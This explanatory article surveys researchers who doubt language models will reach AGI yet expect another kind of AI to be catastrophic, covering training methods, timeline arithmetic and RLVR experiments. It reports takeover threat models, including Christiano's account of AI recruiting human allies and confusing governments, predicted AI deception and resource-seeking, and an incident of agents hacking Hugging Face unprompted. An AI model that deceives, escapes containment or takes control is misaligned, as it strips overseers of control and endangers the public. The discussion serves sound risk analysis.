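# AI-risk researchers who doubt language models but expect AGI from another kind of AI

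## What language models are and who doubts them

A large language model (LLM) is an AI that first learns to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, and many of the researchers who worry about AI escaping human control expect the danger to come from successors to these models. A few are just as worried but think language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work out and carry through open-ended projects as people can, without human help. They expect some other kind of AI to become AGI and, by default, to kill everyone. Steven Byrnes has argued this at the greatest length. Thane Ruthenis and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen hold related views for partly different reasons.

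### How engineers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, dates neural networks to the 1950s, modern deep learning to 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind today's models, to 2017. It gives 2022 for chatbots and 2024 for models that reason at length before answering.

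A language model is first trained to predict text. Engineers gather an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 6.6 bits for a probability of one in a hundred. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network that predicts well can also write by picking a likely next token, adding it to the passage, and repeating the process.

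This is imitative learning, or learning to produce what a person would have produced. A network trained this way learns more than facts. In the discussion under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes points out that a network with no other training may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. That is only a prediction about how people talk, but if the network is connected to software that can act on its words, the same prediction becomes something close to pursuing a goal.

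After this stage, a network will continue any text in any plausible direction, which makes it a poor assistant. Engineers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to predict a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers or problems that experts have worked through in writing. The network is still learning by imitation. Engineers call everything after the first stage post-training. A primer from PyTorch, a widely used software project for building neural networks, describes the purpose of post-training as teaching models to answer in ways people like, and to reason.

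In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries things, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer. The version that matters most here is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, a model can learn to fix bugs in code without being shown a correct repair. It writes several repairs for a bug, a program runs the code's tests on each, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable.

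Before answering, a current model usually writes out its working, often at great length, in a chain of thought. In RLVR, the reward generally depends only on the final answer, so training favours whatever working leads to correct answers, even if a person wouldn't have written it that way.

The RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* compares the parts of training to a cake, an analogy the AI researcher Yann LeCun introduced in 2016. Prediction is the cake, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. The lecture adds that for models that act as agents, reinforcement learning may now be a larger part of training than the cherry suggests, at least in computing power. Byrnes repeats a guess that RLVR takes about 20% of training compute, and people disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from it.

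Once training ends, the company normally freezes the model's weights. The model then works with what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. A user can paste in a manual the model has never seen and get sensible answers about it, but the model retains nothing from the manual once it leaves the window. Ruthenis (2025), in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, loosely compares the context window to human working memory, except that people can hold only about seven things in mind, while engineers can keep making the window bigger.

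Companies also wrap models in scaffolding, software that gives them tools, feeds results back to them and splits a job among several copies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the fullest statement of his position, Byrnes uses "LLM" for the whole family, including models that handle images and sound, post-training, tools and scaffolding. This makes his claim a strong one, because he can't later defend it by saying that he only meant text predictors.

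### What they mean by AGI and superintelligence

People use "AGI" for anything from a good chatbot to a godlike machine, so anyone who claims that language models won't reach it needs to define it. Under a test Byrnes offered in June 2025, an AGI could write a business plan, found the company, and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He judged the AIs of that time to be nowhere near this. If people were like them, he wrote, we could do parts of running a company but would need something like angels to keep stepping in, hand out the tasks, and hold the project together.

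Few people could pass that test alone either, but groups of people do, and Byrnes allows AGIs to work in groups too. The main requirement is that they get no outside help.

Byrnes also defines AGI by its ability to figure out things it doesn't yet know, rather than by how much it knows. The human brain is basically one design in 8 billion copies, and a person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brain first. Economists who treat AI as a normal technology expect people to do research and development for each new use, while researchers who expect AGI from language models tend to think that AIs will do that work. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would make most of it unnecessary, because the AGI would learn each new job by itself.

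He uses "superintelligence" (ASI) to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. For example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency when someone first asks, but after a day of reading everything relevant and experimenting with the code, it would understand the subject more deeply than any human expert.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as anything that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out, doing a great deal of it, and using the results to build powerful things. He adds that an AI could threaten everyone without being AGI, for example a fairly narrow program that found ways to build things atom by atom.

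Ruthenis judges whether a system is an AGI partly by its internal structure. In a September 2025 comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he imagined an infinitely large flowchart that lists what a general intelligence would do next after every possible series of observations. Run on an impossibly powerful computer, the flowchart would serve as an AGI for all practical purposes, but he would still deny that it had the structure of one. He thinks language models are finite approximations of such a flowchart, and that they get worse quickly as the computer becomes less powerful.

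A language model that built the billion-dollar company unaided would meet Byrnes's definition and prove him wrong, but Ruthenis could accept the achievement and still say that the model wasn't a general intelligence internally. His definition may turn out to be right about the mechanism, but it is much harder to check from outside, so the company test is better for judging whether language models have reached AGI.

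In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis listed observations that would change his mind about language models. One reader complained that this amounted to waiting until they already were AGI. Another defended him, arguing that people have often thought a task required general intelligence until a narrow program did it, as happened with chess, so any test still worth using will be close to AGI itself. The defender accepted that, as a result, nobody may be able to tell AGI is imminent until the last moment. Byrnes has a similar difficulty. In July 2026 he wrote that he finds it tricky to turn the limitation he has in mind into concrete predictions about what future language models will and won't do.

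### Three claims

In this debate, a paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning. The new-paradigm view consists of three claims about paradigms, and a person can accept one without the others.

Byrnes believes that language models will not reach AGI. He wrote in June 2025 that no amount of RLVR, scaffolding or anything else would get them to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". In July 2026 he repeated that people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models can't and never will. Both times he said he was stating this belief without arguing for it there. He does not mean that language models will stop improving. In June 2026 he added a note to an older essay, *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, regretting the word "plateau". He observed that chess engines still get better with every release and are not going to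 take over the world.

**Another kind of AI will reach AGI.** Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which learns by some method that nobody has worked out yet. Ruthenis expects someone to find a different approach, which could be completely new or just "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". That last possibility makes the first two claims hard to separate. If a modest change to a language model produced AGI next year, Ruthenis could call it the new approach, and his opponents would call it a language model. The sensible way to decide is by how the system learns. It counts as another kind of AI if it gets its abilities mainly by some route other than imitating people. More data, more RLVR and better scaffolding don't turn a language model into another kind of AI.

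These researchers expect the new kind of AI to be extremely dangerous. Ruthenis wrote that by default everyone will die within a year of its discovery. Benson-Tilsen wrote, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." Byrnes expects that, without some conceptual breakthrough, the new AI will deceive people and won't care whether they live or die. He is baffled that so many reasonable people put P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, at 50% or below.

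*New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a popular argument that language models can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be too far off to worry about. LeCun, who also thinks language models are a dead end, published a plan in 2022 for a different kind of AI. Byrnes agrees with him about language models but completely disagrees about whether to build the alternative, and wrote a reply arguing that the plan leaves the alignment problem (getting an AI to want what its makers intend) unsolved. According to Byrnes's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, LeCun has never answered the reply and still insists that he has a great plan for alignment.

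### Byrnes, Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen

Byrnes is a physicist by training who works on AI safety in Boston, focusing on the algorithms of the brain. He expects AGI to learn and choose by the same principles as the human brain. He calls this brain-like AGI and studies how to make it safe. He admits that he could be wrong about language models and wants far more people working on their dangers. He leans towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity, but he is less confident about this than about his other predictions. He considers brain-like AGI a more likely, scarier and more neglected threat.

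Ruthenis writes about alignment and AI progress on the forum LessWrong. In 2025 he deliberately used the best models of the day for mathematics and programming. He found them useful, but became surer that they would not scale to AGI. He describes them as sleepwalking, responding to a blend of similar problems from their training instead of the one in front of them. He defers to Byrnes on what a new paradigm might look like, but has put clearer numbers on his doubts. In October 2025 he gave language models a 5% chance of already being generally intelligent and a 10% chance of becoming so. He gave another 5% to their never becoming AGI but automating research on language models and ending up alarmingly capable. The remaining 80% went to their doing neither, or automating that research in some disappointing way. He added that he wouldn't stand by the exact figures, but they imply about an 85%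 chance that language models won't become AGI, which is well short of certainty.

Benson-Tilsen works on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, and he sees a shortage of ideas as the obstacle to AGI. He says a language model's concepts can combine in new ways but don't grow or change to fit a new situation the way human concepts do. He expects AGI to need a set of deep insights about intelligence and doesn't know how many are still missing, so his forecast extends much further into the future than the other two. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), an exchange with a fellow researcher, he complained that people trying to reduce the risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. He favours slower projects, including raising human intelligence in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

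### How unusual the view is

Byrnes estimated in *Foom & Doom 1* that "probably >95%" of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. This is the impression of one person in the field, who did no survey. He thinks the group includes pretty much everyone at several organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the government AI safety institutes. He also scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment, before he found one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed that they would scale to superintelligence.

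Twenty posts are weak evidence for a figure as high as 95%. If the true share of such posts were 90%, all twenty would still be of that kind about one time in eight. People's writing also may not show what they believe, since a researcher may study language models because they are the AI available to study. Byrnes partly concedes this. He wrote that many of these people, if asked directly whether AI methods might change in some important way before superintelligence, will say that of course they might, but that they answer any other question about the future of AI as if no such change were coming. His 95% is best read as a guess about how many people work from that assumption, and it may well overstate how many would defend it if pressed.

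## Why a later date does not mean a smaller danger

If most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from language models, someone who decides that language models will fall short of AGI may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes complains that many people seem to believe either that language models will reach AGI within a couple of years or that AGI is hype. He imagines campaigners explaining that they focus on language models because people have warned about unspecified future AI since Alan Turing 75 years ago, and hardly anyone cared until the warnings were about chatbots they could see for themselves. That focus won the campaigners an audience, but it also made it easy to mistake doubts about language models for doubts about the danger.

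Even if AGI is decades away, it takes one argument to show that the danger is small and another to show that it can wait. The usual reasoning is that language models can't reach AGI, so AGI is far off, and the danger is therefore small or can wait. The first step also assumes that nobody will find another route to AGI soon, which Byrnes disputes.

### Five questions that people answer together

The reasoning feels natural because people tend to give one answer to five questions: whether language models are enough for AGI, when AGI will come, how fast takeoff will be, how hard alignment is, and how likely disaster is. (Takeoff is the passage from the first clearly relevant AI of a paradigm to superintelligence.)

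Doubting language models doesn't commit anyone to a date for AGI. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that the next paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, and added that nobody really knows. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who also expects AGI to need something beyond language models, argued the same year that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%.

The kind of AI doesn't determine the speed of takeoff either. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters who expect AGI to come from language models, the world changes radically within months, after AIs do the equivalent of millions of years of human research. Byrnes expects a takeoff of two years at most because he thinks the new kind of AI will need very little further work once it does anything impressive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that a weaker version of any new paradigm would come first and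 that people might well combine it with language models. He therefore expects a slower takeoff even if Byrnes is right about the paradigm.

A fast takeoff also does not mean that alignment is hard. Byrnes expects both, but he says one could imagine an aligned AI that quickly gains the power to crush all opposition, sets up a "long reflection" on what should happen next, goes along with the result, and shuts itself down.

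Even solving alignment might not prevent disaster. Byrnes cites Michael Nielsen, who argues that a world with many powerful AIs could still be ruined because people fail to coordinate over very destructive technologies. Alignment could also prove impossibly hard without causing harm, if governments stopped everyone from building AGI.

In surveys, AI researchers have given distant dates for human-level AI and still expressed serious fears about it. A review of forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reports that in a 2023 survey the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey the year before. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of those who answered the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent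 and severe loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed a risk of extinction. He has a point, since the review also notes that people answer such questions substantially differently depending on the wording. The 5% figure is therefore uncertain, and both figures are now old. But many of these researchers evidently didn't think that a wait of more than twenty years made the risk negligible.

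### What a delay does to the risk

The standard argument that advanced AI is dangerous doesn't involve language models or dates. AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research sets it out. People find it very hard to specify an objective correctly, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. An AI more capable than people would therefore very likely pursue something its makers didn't want, and they couldn't prevent it. The danger would be greater because staying in existence and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so the AI would have reason to seek both. In 1951, Turing already expected machines to take control. His argument may be wrong, but a delay of 25 years doesn't refute it.

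A delay does affect the chance that AGI arrives within a given period. The chance of disaster in that period is the chance that AGI arrives, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does:

P(disaster within 25 years) = P(AGI within 25 years) × P(disaster, given AGI)

In an invented example, Forecaster A has a median estimate of 4 years until AGI, gives it a 90% chance of arriving within 25 years, and thinks there is a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. Forecaster B has a median estimate of 15 years, gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 25 years, and thinks there is an 80% chance of disaster if it arrives.

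| | Median date for AGI | AGI within 25 years | Disaster, given AGI | Disaster within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 4 years | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B (invented) | 15 years | 70% | 80% | 56% |

B expects AGI much later than A but sees three times the danger. A may still be more worried about the next few years. A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first four years, which makes the chance of disaster 10%, and B would have to give AGI a 12.5% chance in those years to match that. Over longer periods, B's estimate of the risk passes A's maximum of 20% once B's chance that AGI has arrived exceeds 25%, and it reaches 40% by year 15.

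The gap between A and B comes from the 20% and 80% figures. If both forecasters had the same figure, B's risk would be smaller than A's. The example therefore shows that the date alone doesn't determine the size of the danger, but it doesn't show that a new kind of AI is more dangerous than a language model. That depends on whether the new kind would be harder to align, as Byrnes believes.

It also assumes that disaster is equally likely whenever AGI arrives. If people used the extra years to make AGI safer, B's 80% would fall. It would have to fall to about 26% to bring B's total down to A's, and that would take research as well as time.

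### Whether the work can wait

Byrnes tells people who want to wait that a danger 25 years away obviously calls for urgent planning now. People plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure, their own health and retirement. He wrote that if AGI were 25 years away, he would be much more likely to die from superintelligence than from all other causes combined, even though he isn't that young. He doesn't think his decisions depend much on whether superintelligence comes in 5 years or 25, because people should plan for both.

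The comparison with retirement makes his case look a little stronger than it is. People who save for retirement know roughly what they will need, and money saved early will still be useful, but research on an AI that nobody has designed might turn out to be about the wrong thing.

The best argument for waiting is that people will know more later. The AAAI report gives the example of shaping a model's behaviour by writing principles for it in plain English, such as telling it to pick the response that sounds most like a peaceful, ethical and wise person. Even five years earlier, according to the report, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea that this could guide a leading AI. Someone who set out to make AI safe in 2015 would have had little reason to work on it. But the report also calls today's alignment methods extremely brittle, so researchers have found new methods over time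 but not yet reliable ones.

Early work can also be wasted or do harm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, writes that none of the safety work sponsored by people who fear extinction has led to a demonstrated, implemented solution to the core problem. He thinks a decade of their warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that AI could end the world put in more money. If he's right about the money, some early work did harm. But a decade without a solution is also what we would expect if the problem takes a very long time to solve, in which case starting late would be a mistake.

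Discounting means counting a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. At 3% a year, a loss 25 years away counts for about 48% of its full size, and at 5% for about 30%. Many philosophers reject discounting when the loss is human lives, but even for someone who accepts it, it doesn't remove the problem. If AGI arrives exactly on A's and B's median dates, which are 11 years apart, the discount rate would have to be about 11% a year for B's 56% to count for no more than A's 18%.

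Putting off the work also requires some confidence that AGI won't arrive in the meantime. If the chance of AGI were spread evenly over Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years, a simplification he doesn't make, someone who waited ten years to start would have a one in four chance of being too late.

A more careful plan would be to wait for a sign, such as a new kind of AI that starts doing impressive things, and then work very hard. Whether this is sensible depends much more on how fast takeoff is than on when it happens. Byrnes thinks the new AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, so people would have to prepare while it still seemed irrelevant. In the slower takeoff that Greenblatt describes, people could study a weaker version first, and waiting would be much more sensible.

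Byrnes also answers the worry about studying the wrong thing by saying that researchers can study brains today if the next paradigm works like the brain. If it doesn't, much of his own work may be wasted. That risk is a reason to spread early research over several possible kinds of AI, and perhaps to spend little on it, but it's hard to see how it could justify doing none.

### Who doubts language models and who is afraid

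Doubts about language models are much more common among AI researchers in general than among people in AI safety, if Byrnes's guess of 95% is right. For its 2025 report, the AAAI surveyed its community and got 475 responses, 67% from people working mainly in universities and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

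This is weaker support for Byrnes than it looks. The question was about scaling, so a person could answer "unlikely" and still expect language models to reach AGI with better training methods, which Byrnes also rules out. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those about robots and other AIs with bodies, for example, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people. The survey is also from early 2025 at the latest, which is a long time ago in AI.

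The respondents' doubts about scaling didn't correspond to a single view of the danger. The Decoder also reports that 70% opposed a pause in research until safety mechanisms exist, while 82% wanted AGI under public control if a private company built it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the AAAI's panel, has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. He is also a critic of the "vast investments in scaling", as he called them in a comment reported by TechSpot.

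LeCun is now trying to build an alternative to language models at his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The interview followed several incidents of AIs getting out of hand, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. LeCun called such incidents totally preventable and blamed the badly designed enclosures meant to contain the agents, which he said were doing exactly what people had asked. Better enclosures would surely help. But an AI that does what people asked and still causes trouble sounds a lot like King Midas's problem, which would be more serious with an AI that was better at escaping its enclosure.

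LeCun gave more reasons in Seoul that October, according to a Korean news report, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, that superhuman AI can't appear suddenly because AI improves gradually in many fields, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. The first reason doesn't apply to the AI he hopes to build. The other two are claims about takeoff and alignment that he could hold even if AGI were coming next year, so his disagreement with Byrnes has little to do with when AGI will arrive.

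Marcus raised another objection in September 2026, when he wrote that he had never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every last human. It is fair to ask for that explanation, and a later date for AGI would neither provide it nor make it unnecessary. Marcus accepts that people at the AI companies are sincerely afraid, and he quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over, at least not now or anytime soon. He says superintelligence doesn't exist yet but presumably will eventually, and his headline is only about 2030. Byrnes was also sceptical in 2025 that anyone would build superintelligence within five years, although he wouldn't rule it out, so the two may disagree less about 2030 than about 2045.

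François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, is harder to classify. In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) presents his complaint that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" as a criticism of the industry's enthusiasm for language models. The complaint shows that Chollet doubts language models are the route to AGI, but not whether he thinks AGI could cause human extinction. Byrnes wants AGI to come later, so he would presumably welcome such a setback.

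The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closest to the usual reasoning, arguing that only a true AGI could take over the world, that it almost certainly won't exist by 2032, and that it would be very unwise to plan one's life around technology that may never appear. Unlike LeCun's and Marcus's arguments, this one depends on the date. It is a good argument against giving up a pension because one expects the world to end in 2030, but a much weaker one against Byrnes, whose range extends to 2050, especially since the critic admits that beyond the next few years nobody can tell when AGI will come.

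Paul Christiano disagrees with Byrnes about the route to AGI but agrees with him about the danger. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if the companies go at full speed without precautions. He also wants the companies to immediately stop working on better algorithms, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover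 risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Christiano puts the risk of takeover above 10% and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. Assuming only a superintelligence could take over, this implies more than a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year at full speed. So he is alarmed partly because he expects superintelligence soon and partly because he doubts that anyone could control it. He thinks no current approach has better than even odds of doing so.

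Christiano's warning also partly avoids Marcus's objection, because he defines a takeover as AIs being in control and people no longer being able to stop them. He thinks it's reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider a takeover a catastrophe even if they didn't. He also doesn't picture a war with all the humans on one side. In a lecture that Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said an AI could recruit human allies, play people off against each other, and leave the public unsure whether an AI, a company or the government was responsible.

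If language models stopped improving in 2027, Christiano would presumably have to lower his estimates for the next few years by a lot, while Byrnes could keep his because he never expected language models to reach AGI. Yet Christiano told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, and Byrnes had said much the same about himself 17 months earlier, assuming that AGI was 25 years away.

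## Do language models get their abilities by copying people?

Byrnes's doubts about language models begin with how they learn. In July 2026 he argued that most of their abilities still come from imitative learning, and that reinforcement learning adds comparatively little despite the attention it gets. He counts both pretraining, the first stage of text prediction, and supervised fine-tuning as imitation.

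He accepts that RLVR matters in practice. A model that succeeds nine times in ten is worth far more than one that succeeds one time in a thousand, and he expects companies to use RLVR more and more. His claim is about where most of the abilities came from, which is hard to assess because the answer changes a lot depending on how you measure "most".

### Counting bits

Byrnes starts with how much information a network gets from pretraining. The network learns a little from every token, because it is adjusted according to how good each prediction was. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes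 about 16 bits, so an untrained network can learn at most that much from each token. A network that has learned how common each token is has about 11 bits per token left to learn, and one that is well into its training and can use the preceding text has about 3. As a rough check, Ord notes that GPT-4 had about 10¹² weights, which can store perhaps 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to about 3 bits per token.

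In RLVR, the model writes an entire attempt and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives, on average, 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.08 bits when it succeeds one time in a hundred, and nothing when it always fails. Ord estimates that early reasoning models used roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that works through a million tokens before anyone checks the result gets at most a millionth of a bit per token.

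Byrnes's estimate is that if RLVR took half of all training compute, it might supply 0.01% of the information. He didn't show his working, but Ord's figures lead to about the same place. If a token costs the same in both kinds of training, half the compute means half the tokens, and RLVR's share is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 3) ≈ 0.003%.

Attempts of about 3,300 tokens would give a share of 0.01%, and attempts of a million tokens about 0.00003%. If RLVR uses 20% of the compute, as Byrnes now guesses, each share falls to a quarter of its value. So 0.01% is more likely to overstate RL's share than to understate it.

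As Ord says, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. A reward that gives partial credit could also carry more than one bit. Some information has little value, such as Ord's example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which pretraining teaches in the same way as everything else.

### Whether a few bits can matter most

The best objection to Byrnes builds on that last caveat. One of his readers pointed out that pretraining teaches a model details such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a complete RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of code. Good general habits of reasoning might be similarly compact. A stage of training that supplied only those habits would add very few bits, yet it could make most of the difference to what the model can do. Byrnes accepted the point about the pastry but warned against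 treating everything learned in pretraining as trivia.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge (2026) asks why reinforcement learning (RL) works so well on language models when it gives them so few bits of information. RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, and within a few hundred or a few thousand it can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly. Millidge's explanation is that pretraining's bits mostly help the model predict all sorts of text and improve its success at any given task only as a by-product, while RL's single bit is entirely about success at the task.

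He supports this by comparing RL with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. This training gives the model a target at every token, so judging by the number of bits, it should be vastly better than RL, but it works less well. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model already predicts its own writing and has less to learn from it than from someone else's. Still, the number of bits available is clearly a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

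Millidge thinks RL can move a model only a short distance, though in a very precise direction. It works when the model already succeeds now and then, and it could never teach a network language from scratch. This is why companies add "mid-training", a stage before RL in which the model imitates text that resembles the behaviour they want. Byrnes recommended the post and saw no conflict with his own. The two posts are compatible because RL is powerful when imitation has already taught the model enough to succeed sometimes.

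Another reader asked why companies would spend 20% or more of their compute on RL if it contributes so little, when they could move money to pretraining until an extra dollar brought the same improvement in both. Byrnes replied that RLVR makes a small but extremely valuable change, and that companies know no cheaper way to get it except by having one model imitate another that already reasons well, which doesn't help whoever is building the best model. A third reader added that the split shows only what an extra dollar spent on each would achieve. Pretraining has already had so much compute that ten times more would remove only about 11% of the error it can still remove, so heavy spending on RL doesn't show that RL provides most of a model's abilities.

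Byrnes's argument is weaker when he moves from information to weights. He wrote that unless the learning rates are drastically different, RLVR would also account for about 0.01% of the changes to a model's weights. But when an attempt succeeds, training adjusts the weights to make every token in it more probable, even though the reward carried only one bit. A reader who raised this objection cited a language model's estimate that a token in pretraining shifts the weights about three times as much as a token in RL. With equal numbers of tokens in each, RL would then make about 25% of the changes. That estimate is weak evidence, and many of the changes may cancel out. Another reader passed on a colleague's summary of the research, that post-training changes a model rather little. Still, RLVR's share of the weight changes has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from its share of the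 information.

Imitation and RL are also hard to separate in the companies' own training. The same reader believes that the companies often have a person correct a model until it solves a problem, then train it on the solution with the corrections removed. They may also let a model solve a problem after reading part of a textbook, then train it on the solution without the textbook. The reader thought such methods could easily multiply RL's contribution by more than ten. A tenfold increase would raise that contribution from 0.01% to 0.1%, and much of the increase would have come from people.

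### Readable reasoning and paid experts

Byrnes also argues from the chains of thought that finished models write. Imitation teaches a model to reason in human language. Since RLVR usually rewards only the answer, a model that RL had thoroughly changed would presumably write chains of thought that looked like random tokens. Actual chains of thought can be pretty weird, but people can still mostly follow them.

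Readers raised two good doubts about this. Human mathematicians have insights that they can't put into words at first but later write up in ordinary language, so readable reasoning may hide unfamiliar thinking. And a language model carries its reasoning forward mainly as text, so it may keep using human language simply because that works. Byrnes answered with the example of a teenager who starts studying number theory and reaches the frontier of the subject many years later. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, even the parts in plain words. RLVR hasn't changed models as thoroughly as those years changed her. This seems right, but it only rules out a total transformation, and RLVR could still change models a good deal.

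His evidence from spending is weaker. Companies still pay for material for their models to imitate, especially, he thinks, worked solutions by experts. He found a claim that each company spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, but that figure also covers the tasks and automatic checkers that RL needs, and he couldn't separate the two. He concludes only that companies spend some money on imitation.

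### Experiments on what RLVR adds

A more direct approach is to compare a base model, fresh from pretraining, with the same model after RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave both versions many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a large *k* reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

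The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, while the tests on programming and on problems with pictures used other models. The RLVR versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its RLVR version with 128 attempts each. During one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

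Base models could have reached correct answers by lucky guessing, so Yue and colleagues checthe reasoning. Among the hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one properly reasoned solution. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and sometimes makes it lose the ability to find others. They limited this conclusion to current methods, and suggested that longer training and tasks with many rounds of action might change it. Companies have since been moving toward both.

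If RL only makes a model favour its own better answers, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method picks each complete answer *x* in proportion to *p*(*x*)⁴, where *p*(*x*) is the probability the base model gives it, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely to be picked. Computing this for every possible answer is infeasible, so their program writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point onwards, keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities the model gives the two versions, and repeats.

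On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached with RL. On programming problems, its score rose from 32.9% to 57.3%, compared with 53.7% with RL. The method needs almost nine times as many tokens. The comparison also favors it somewhat, because the RL versions had trained only on mathematics, and one of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, was worse at programming after training than before. Just making the model choose likelier tokens at each step, an old technique that needs little extra computation, had already raised the mathematics score to 69.0%.

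Others have since made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a version that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, traced the effect to a few points where the model is unsure what to write next, and concentrated the rewriting there.

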